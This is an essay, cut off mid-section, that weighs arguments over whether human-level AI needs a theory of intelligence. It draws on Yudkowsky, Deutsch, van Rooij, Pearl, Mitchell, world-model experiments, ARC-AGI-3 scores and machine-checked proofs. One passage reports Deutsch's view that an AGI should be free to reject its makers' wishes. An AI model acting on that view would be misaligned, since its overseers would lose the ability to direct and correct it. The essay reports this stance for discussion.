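Some pessimists think that ignorance about intelligence blocks the search for human-level AI rather than just slowing it. They argue that people will not build such AI, or at least not by machine learning, until someone fills a particular gap in our knowledge. They disagree about what the gap is, so one of their arguments can fail without damaging the others.

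### Building without a specification

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can build what they cannot specify.
2. Nobody can specify intelligence.
3. So nobody can build an intelligent machine until someone works out what intelligence is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Artificial Addition* (2007) makes it seem almost obvious that human-level AI requires a theory of intelligence. He imagines a world where people evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain a table of sums that experts typed in by hand, for numbers up to a hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays an error. The best experts think machines are at least a century away from adding as well as a twelve-year-old.

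People in this world propose different remedies. Some want to type in more sums, and others want a machine that learns sums by looking at sets of apples or reading the Web. Still others would copy evolution or scan a brain. One person is waiting for enough computing power, which he expects between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on 27 April 2031. Another recommends neural networks because people can train them without knowing how they work.

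Anyone who can add sees that all of this is unnecessary, because a short rule about carrying digits works for every number. Yudkowsky argues that the researchers will try anything except clearing up their own confusion. He compares them to someone who shoots blindfolded at a distant target and protests that nobody can prove he will miss.

He also gives a real example. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglar much less likely. Logicians invented dozens of special logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl's graphical models, which combine probabilities with a diagram of what influences what, handle them all in the same way, so nobody has to write a special rule about earthquakes. Suppose that burglars and earthquakes each come on one night in 1,000, that either always sets off the alarm, and that nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the probability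 of a burglar rises from 0.1% to about 50%. When the owner hears about the earthquake, it falls back to 0.1%.

The thought experiment makes a good case that understanding addition is the best way to build a calculator. But it doesn't show that the other ways would fail, and one of them has already worked in the story, since evolution gave these people the ability to add without specifying anything. The small network that learned addition from till receipts is another counterexample, but an imperfect one, because each unit of a neural network adds up its inputs, so nobody could build one in a world without artificial addition.

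Even learning addition from the Web has worked, up to a point. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mainly on web text, to predict the next token. In OpenAI's tests, after seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones, 25% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. Like Yudkowsky's calculators, it failed on large numbers, but its programmers had not typed in any sums. Later models do much better, partly because they write out intermediate steps.

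The word "specify" is ambiguous when applied to such systems. The designers of a learning system specify an architecture, some training data and an objective, but not how the finished network will work. If specifying a machine means describing how it works, people can build machines they cannot specify. If it only means choosing an objective, they probably can't build a machine without specifying it, but they may be able to specify enough to produce intelligence. They would only have to find an objective that happens to lead to it, and evolution produced intelligence with an objective as crude as leaving descendants.

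A pessimist can reply that an objective is useless if a machine can meet it without becoming intelligent. Suppose the adding network trains on prices below 100 and its weights stop at 1.001 instead of 1. Its totals for those prices are wrong by less than 0.2, which is hard to notice, but its total for a million plus a million is wrong by 2,000. Someone who understood addition would know which weights were right. This is a serious worry about whether networks generalise, and there are many more ways to be nearly right about intelligence than about addition. Still, the engineer could find the error by testing a few larger sums, and she would need only their correct answers to do so, not a theory of arithmetic.

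Yudkowsky concluded, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." One reader replied that shooting at random is still more likely to hit the target than not shooting. Another thought that shooting systematically would take exponentially many shots. Both accepted that the archer learns nothing from his misses. Gradient descent is more like shooting with a friend who says after each arrow how far it missed and in which direction. The archer then doesn't need to see the target, but his friend must be watching the right one. By 2025 Yudkowsky was warning that companies might build superhuman AI without understanding it, so he evidently no longer thinks that building it requires understanding it.

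### Deutsch on creating explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, thinks that the missing knowledge is philosophical. In his essay *Creative blocks* (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, because a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. He had proved this in the 1980s. But he also says that the attempt to build AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. His argument runs roughly as follows:

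1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Nobody knows how people do this, and programmers cannot specify it as they specify other tasks.
3. Improving a machine's other abilities does not bring it any closer.
4. So AGI will have to wait for a breakthrough in our understanding of how people create explanations.

Deutsch means more by an explanation than a formula that gives the right predictions. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, retells Deutsch's favourite example. The ancient Greeks explained the seasons by the recurring sadness of the goddess Demeter. This is a bad explanation because one could replace Demeter with another god, or change what makes her sad, and account for any pattern of weather. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is *hard to vary* because the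 geometry of the tilt determines which half of the planet gets more sunlight in which month.

One objection to Deutsch's first premise is that not everyone seems to have this ability. He holds that every human being is a "universal explainer", who could in principle explain anything that anyone else can. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast told him that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch can answer that people differ in what they know and care about, and that anyone might create such a theory with enough time and interest. No one can run an experiment to check this, so the premise is difficult to test.

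Deutsch gives a better argument for the claim that programmers can't specify creativity. A customer who wants a program to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit could in principle list every correct output in advance. But if he listed the acceptable outputs of a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, he would have created the explanations himself, and none of them would be new.

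But a specification can be a test rather than a list. Someone who cannot prove a theorem can still write a program that checks proofs line by line, and specify the goal as any proof the program accepts. Deutsch's supporters can reply that science has no such checker. A theory may fit all the data and still be a bad explanation, as the story of Demeter could after enough adjustments. Elton notes that nobody had formalised what makes an explanation hard to vary, and suggests measuring how many versions of a model make the same predictions, or how much a model has to change to fit new data. If either measure worked, engineers could score explanations and search for good ones without knowing how people think of them. Deutsch's point would then be an argument for a better test, as the pessimists' complaint about steering was.

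Deutsch's claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" bears more directly on deep learning than his other claims. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, lists it alongside his point that AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. An ordinary AI system is good if it does what its makers want, whereas an AGI, as Deutsch imagines it, would be a person who could reject their wishes and think of something better. Deutsch (2019) therefore argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that AGIs should be free to make their own conjectures.

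This claim fits badly with Deutsch's admission that nobody knows how creativity works. If nobody knows, it is hard to rule out that better memory, search or pattern recognition is part of it. One reader in an online discussion of *Creative blocks* argued that creativity must involve some kind of search, so better search methods would help. In another discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader counted Pearl's graphical models and some neural networks as real advances. Deutsch's own philosophy gives both readers some support. He follows Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and eliminate the bad ones. A machine that is better at guessing or eliminating would seem to have part of what it needs.

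In his essay, Deutsch mentions research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviour from each other without understanding what it is for. Gorillas could presumably collect many such behaviours and never explain anything. The example refutes the claim that accumulating useful behaviour always leads to explanation, but it does not show that the two never go together.

More recently, Deutsch has emphasized motives. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 would solve quantum gravity and tell the story of how it did so. Deutsch argues that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling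 their story, including how they chose what to work on.

This makes his position harder to refute but less relevant to HLMI. A system that did every job an average adult can do, but only on request, would meet Cremer's definition but not Deutsch's. So Deutsch could be right that nobody will create an artificial person without a new theory, even if the optimists are right that trial and error will produce AI that meets Cremer's definition.

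### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. They represent the situation as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated it can be.

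Dr. Ingenia has every advantage. Her data contain no errors, she can have as many random examples as she has time to collect, and she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents. She also knows that a suitable program exists. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies:

*P*(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation *s*, and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random guess is a human-like behaviour. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With two possible behaviours, of which one is human-like, a situation length of 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, her program has to be right only 51% of the time. She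 doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible either.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as fast as a fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

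The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string and a digit, 0 or 1. They are told that either some short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, although nobody has proved it.

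Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it was right 51% of the time, she would know that a perfect program existed, because otherwise no program could do so well. About 40,000 fresh examples would distinguish 51% from 50% fairly reliably, and she could repeat the procedure to make a mistake very unlikely. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem has no fast solution, a fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

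To get from this theorem to a conclusion about AI, van Rooij and colleagues need the following argument:

1. Anyone who creates human-like AI by machine learning has solved AI-by-Learning.
2. AI-by-Learning is intractable.
3. So nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are at best "decoys".

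Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, rejects the inference that building human-like AI would mean solving the problem in the theorem. An engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof concerns a method that works on *any* examples a computer can generate quickly, related to people or not. The proof uses the same letter for both, which hides the change. It requires Dr. Ingenia's method to handle the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, but a method that learns very well from people might fail on those.

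Guerzhoy points out that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would show that no network can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones by their average brightness. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in a particular case, depending on the structure of that case.

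Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can also have built-in assumptions that suit the task, as convolutional networks do for photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reports the theorem that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

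Defenders of the proof might reply that human behaviour is so open-ended that it includes the hard cases too. Van Rooij and colleagues think that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. A person could, for example, encrypt messages with a secret list of coin tosses, and no machine could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy answers that this is true but uninteresting, because nobody expects human-level AI to guess secret coin tosses. It is also far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than ones like those already in the training data.

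Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than guessing, which weakens this defence further. The low standard strengthens the theorem, since even that small improvement is intractable for arbitrary examples. But it also means that a few hard cases are not enough to make her fail. If 98% of situations were as unpredictable as a coin toss and the other 2% were easy, a program could get the easy ones right, guess the rest and score 51%. Language models already do far better than guessing at predicting what people write. Chinchilla gave the correct token a typical probability of roughly 13%, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens.

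Success with situations of one size cannot refute a theorem about how the computation required grows with size. Van Rooij and colleagues also expect AI systems to be wrong in "exponentially many situations" and say that rigorous tests reveal this. They may be right about many systems. But their formula weights situations by how often they occur, and exponentially many situations can together be rare enough to make little difference to the score. The theorem therefore can't settle whether the errors matter, which has to be tested by experiment.

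Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like behaviour, but does not claim to have proved that they can. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, such as problems that no computer can solve, problems that take too long to solve and functions that a network cannot represent. It uses the disputed proof as an example of how stating an argument formally helps people find its flaws. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, and anyone who had one would already know a good deal about how people think.

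Van Rooij and colleagues do not expect a theory of intelligence to make human-level AI feasible either. They criticise "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, and want scientists to use ideas about computation to develop theories, without trying to build minds. For example, if a theory implies that people solve a certain problem when they recognise a face, a mathematician can check whether any brain could solve it in the time available. If not, the theory needs changing. Their advice may well be good for psychologists, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

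### An algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2025 that human brains run a fairly simple learning algorithm which language models lack. The argument is more optimistic about AI than the ones above, although it is pessimistic about scaling up today's networks:

1. People owe their general intelligence mainly to one fairly simple learning algorithm.
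2. Language models do not have this algorithm, and more data and computing power will not give it to them.
3. So human-level AI requires someone to discover that algorithm, or another one that does the same job.

The best evidence for a single, general algorithm is that people learn things evolution cannot have prepared them for. Human brains evolved before writing existed, yet they can learn to fly helicopters and do quantum mechanics. The size of the genome also supports a simple algorithm, though this evidence is as uncertain here as it is for the legibility hypothesis. But people may owe much of their success to culture. A child learns quantum mechanics from books and teachers rather than inventing it, and a language model can use the books too.

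Elton makes a similar claim about what is missing. He says the brain has two learning systems. One works much like deep learning and probably handles most perception and movement. The other is creative and produces the hard-to-vary explanations that Deutsch describes, and Elton considers reproducing it a key challenge for AGI. His evidence is that networks fail when conditions differ from their training. A program that played the video game *Breakout* better than people failed when someone moved the paddle 3% higher. A network that Elton and his colleagues had trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would be highly explosive.

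In these examples, particular networks had learned something narrower than their makers hoped. This is weak support for Elton's stronger claim that some kinds of extrapolation will "always" be beyond deep learning. The networks were small and had each learned a single task, so we cannot infer from their failures what a much larger network would learn from much more varied data. An optimist can also suggest that a large enough network might acquire something like the second system through training, so nobody would have to discover it separately.

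Even if Byrnes is right, researchers need only a procedure that works, not a full theory of intelligence. Engineers can write gradient descent in one line, for example, but still can't fully explain why it produces networks that generalise. The brain's algorithm might be similar. Someone could find it by studying the brain, reasoning about learning or trying variants until one learned as quickly as a child, and then spend decades wondering why it worked. They could also discover the algorithm without understanding everything it learns, just as someone can know how children acquire language without knowing French.

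If people must explain intelligence before they can build human-level AI, the explanation would probably appear in scientific journals first, which should give some warning. If they only need an algorithm, the warning could be very short. Byrnes expects that once researchers have the right algorithm, they will need little further work to get from unimpressive results to superhuman ones. If he is right, slow progress with language models would not mean that human-level AI is far away.

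### Forecasts without a theory

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is often counted among the pessimists, but her conclusion is more modest. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* attributes bad forecasts to our limited understanding of intelligence. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2015 a newspaper told its readers that self-driving cars would make them permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. Periods of excitement and generous funding have repeatedly been followed by periods of disappointment, which researchers call AI winters.

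One reason, Mitchell thinks, is that people don't notice how much their own minds do. Simon claimed that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. Recognising her depends on abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and programmers found it much harder to reproduce than algebra, but it feels so effortless that it seems an unpromising subject for research. People also mislead themselves with the names they give their programs and tests. Mitchell cites the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1976 advised programmers to label part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Similarly, a program that beats people on a test called "reading comprehension" may have learned only to exploit patterns in the questions.

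Most of Mitchell's examples are of people who expected too much of machines, but the same ignorance can make people expect too little. She observes that Go and translation between hundreds of languages were easier for machines than many things a small child can do. Her own 2021 essay is another example, since it listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and by the end of 2022 ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations with millions of people.

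So Mitchell's argument is a reason for a forecaster to be less confident, but not to predict a later date. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. If they then realise how little anyone knows about intelligence, they should give more probability to both 2035 and 2150. If they were instead persuaded that human-level AI is impossible without a theory, they should give almost no probability to the years before the theory arrives.

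Optimists may answer that a forecaster can follow a trend without understanding what causes it. A table of high tides at London Bridge dates from the thirteenth century, more than four hundred years before Newton explained the tides. But tides repeat, and nobody has seen human-level AI arrive before. Extrapolating a trend towards it also requires measuring the right thing, and Mitchell doubts that anyone does. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and says that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists cannot assume that their subjects think as adult humans do.

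The interview also mentions Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed that he could add. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been watching the questioners, who unknowingly relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this through careful experiments, without a theory of how horses think or how people add.

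## Whether machines must form explanations of their own

Some pessimists think neural networks learn which things usually occur together but not why, so they expect networks to fail as Clever Hans did. This is the dispute over explanatory, causal models from Cremer's study. The case for needing a theory of intelligence is weaker if networks acquire causal models through ordinary training, because nobody then has to work out how to build them in. If they don't, someone may first have to explain how causal understanding works.

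### The barometer and the storm

A causal model represents what influences what, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed something. In a hypothetical town, air pressure is low on one day in five, and the needle of the town barometer drops on exactly those days. A storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. Low pressure moves the needle and brings the storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather.

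A program that has seen only a record of needle readings and storms can predict very well. When the needle is low, it gives an 80% chance of a storm, which is correct. Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down by hand on a day picked at random. The pressure is still low on only one day in five, so the chance of a storm is:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

Pearl, whose graphical models solved the problem of the burglar alarm, writes the difference like this:

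*P*(storm | needle low) = 0.8, but *P*(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2

The program would still answer 80%, four times too high. More data of the same kind would not help, because the record fits equally well with a world in which the needle causes the storms. The two worlds would produce different data only if someone moved the needle. Pearl therefore argues that observational data alone cannot answer causal questions, and that people also need an experiment or an assumption about what can influence what. In 2018 he described deep learning's achievements as just curve fitting.

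Optimists can accept Pearl's argument and reply that networks have more than passive records to learn from. Text often describes what happened after people intervened, whether by running a medical trial or pulling out a plug, so a language model that predicts such text has to predict the results of actions. This may only teach it causes that people have already found, but an agent that can act can also look for new ones. If it sets the needle low on 50 random days and high on 50 others, it will see about ten storms in each group and can conclude that the needle doesn't cause storms.

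Pearl's argument concerns data, so it applies to people as well as networks. A meteorologist with only the town's record could do no better than the program. The argument shows that a machine needs the right experience or assumptions, but not whether a network will turn that experience into a causal model.

### A network that learned orbits but not gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Newton later found a law of gravitation that explains the ellipses and applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict the planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

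They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions a week or six months apart. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on *R*², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

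Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the same network a little further to predict force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Any learner has to guess beyond its examples, and the way it tends to guess is its *inductive bias*. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest correctly. But when Vafa and colleagues gave the network they tested the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

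They also trained the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. For comparison, they used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, the program found Newton's law all five times.

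This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the simple method was given the planet's mass as an input and nobody could work out that mass from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. But this cannot explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass dropped out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from their paths, and got *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*. That force weakens with distance, but it is not Newton's law.

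The test checks for one particular world model at a time, so a failure doesn't show what the network has learned instead. The network was also small and trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

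Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the positions were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with a random list of numbers for each bin. Before training, the lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the network's map of space was too rough for it to calculate distances accurately.

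Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to the network's internal numbers to find out which quantities they could read off. The result depended on how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) | Fit for the force (*R*²) |
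|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history the network resembles Kepler, and with a short one it resembles Newton. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet with acceleration *a* moves roughly like this:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a* × Δ*t*²

To predict the next position, a network given only two positions almost has to calculate the acceleration, or something equivalent. Two positions are enough because every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in the original experiment, the network would need more information.

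This result gives pessimists some support, because the network produced Newton's quantities only after people who already knew mechanics had restricted its input. Optimists can reply that those people built very little into the network. But the Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions than the one that calculated forces, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured it.

### A game board inside a network

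A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether a network relies on an internal model, researchers have to change that internal model and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022 with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of random games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the researchers could use probes to read from its internal numbers which squares were empty and the colour of the disc on each of the others.

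They then edited those numbers in the middle of a game so that a probe would detect, say, a white disc where there had been a black one. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. Compared with that board, its list of legal moves had an average of about 2.7 errors before the edit and about 0.1 afterwards. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network can't simply have been recalling games from its training data.

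Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, and their results look less encouraging at first. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. A network that had organised what it learned around the board should have given the same label to two sequences of moves that led to the same position. The transformer did no better at this than one with no earlier training on Othello. The Othello-trained transformer tended to treat different positions as the same when they had the same legal moves.

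Another of their experiments points the other way. They trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board. One that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. So by learning to predict moves, the transformer had gained information about the board that helped with a new task, even though it did not always generalise by board position.

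Li and colleagues' network learned how each Othello move changes the board, although nobody had built that in. The board is a very small world, and tracking it falls far short of discovering gravity, but the experiment is good evidence against the claim that networks trained only to predict can never form a world model.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The games in ARC-AGI-3, the test based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, let a machine learn by acting, as Pearl's argument requires. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, but earlier in 2026 the best language models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

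By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit.

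The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that preserving and compressing a model's reasoning made a large difference. Some early failures were therefore probably failures of memory. But the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the Standard harness is large enough to show real progress.

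Astra's notes are more informative than its scores. In one game, Astra recorded which point on the screen rotated a mechanism and which point made it longer. These notes described the effects of the player's actions, and with the Standard harness Astra had to rely on such notes later in the game. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to model a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is a very clear example for any pessimist who wanted to see a machine build a causal model and test it.

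Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The action count excludes whatever Astra learned in training, perhaps including practice on similar games. That learning would count against it under Chollet's own formula. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In the town with the barometer, by contrast, the same action may be followed by a storm one day and sunshine the next, and there is no signal that the player has won.

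### Proofs that machines can check

Mathematics offers another test, because a computer can check a proof even if no person understands it. Lean is a programming language in which a proof compiles only if every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time under the standard equations. Mathematicians had worked on this question for about 90 years. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean version compiled and that mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct.

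Other results have passed similar checks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results by an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate, although people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had failed to solve. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that machine-checked proofs from the company Axiom have also passed human review.

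On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger and less reliable collection of 722 manuscripts. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, which adds that the level of checking varies. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found on the first day, so the unchecked manuscripts should still count as claims.

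Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally typed it into Lean so that it covered only numbers below 100, a proof would compile, but the conjecture would still be open.

The proof about fluids also taught mathematicians very little at first. It runs to 166 pages, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained to NPR that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. A discussion section is largely meant to do that, and Cremer had asked her interviewees why nobody could automate one. OpenAI may simply have published in a hurry, and Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could be useful after serious rewriting. It is also unclear how much of the idea came from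 the machine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a colleague at Anthropic were close to a solution, and Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI had learned about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

### Which predictions failed

Mathematical reasoning was on Cremer and Whittlestone's list of capabilities that AI did not yet have, and the checked proofs show that machines can now do it at a very high level. Astra's play refutes the claim that networks can only fit curves and will never work out causes for themselves, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. Pessimists who doubted that deep learning would lead to long-range planning now have a much weaker case.

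They can reply that these systems are more than larger networks. The fluid proof took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, and better memory handling added 37 points to Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3. This is a fair objection to the view that scaling alone would be enough. But managing a model's memory is ordinary engineering, and it doesn't require an explanation of how people or machines understand causes.

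Deutsch's claim that AI cannot create new explanations has held up better. A proof can be correct without explaining much, and the rules of an ARC game are easier to find than a new law of nature. Errors were also easy to detect for Astra and the proof-writing systems, because a player with a wrong model of a game gets stuck and a wrong proof doesn't compile. The orbit network had no such check, since it could predict positions very well without Newton's law, and much of science lacks one too.

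So networks can form explanatory models when a task is hard to do without them, but may learn a shortcut instead if it predicts just as well. Engineers can often deal with this by choosing better tasks, such as those that require a machine to act or handle changed conditions. They may find such tasks by trial and error, although Liu and colleagues' use of mechanics shows how much it helps to know what kind of explanation to look for.

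A harder test would be to train a network only on text written before 1687, when Newton published his law of gravitation, and see whether it could find the law from Kepler's ellipses and the astronomers' tables. If it did, pessimists would have to give up most of this argument. There may not be enough surviving text from that period to train a large model, so a later discovery might make a more practical test.

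## What explanations have contributed to neural network methods

Liu and colleagues could improve their orbit network because they already understood mechanics. Pessimists would expect most progress in AI to come from this kind of understanding, while optimists would call it a special case, since few tasks have a theory as good as Newton's. The history of particular methods provides some evidence, because inventors usually explained in writing why they thought their methods worked, and other people later checked those explanations.

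### Batch normalisation

In the early 2010s, deep networks for recognising images were slow and awkward to train. A slightly too large step size or badly chosen starting weights could ruin a training run. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a procedure that greatly reduced both problems.

Engineers usually feed a network its examples in small groups, called mini-batches, and correct the weights after each group. For every unit it applies to, batch normalisation adds these steps:

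1. Calculate the mean of the unit's values over the mini-batch.
2. Calculate their variance, which measures how spread out they are.
3. Subtract the mean from each value and divide by the square root of the variance.
4. Multiply the result by a number *γ* and add a number *β*. Gradient descent learns both along with the weights.

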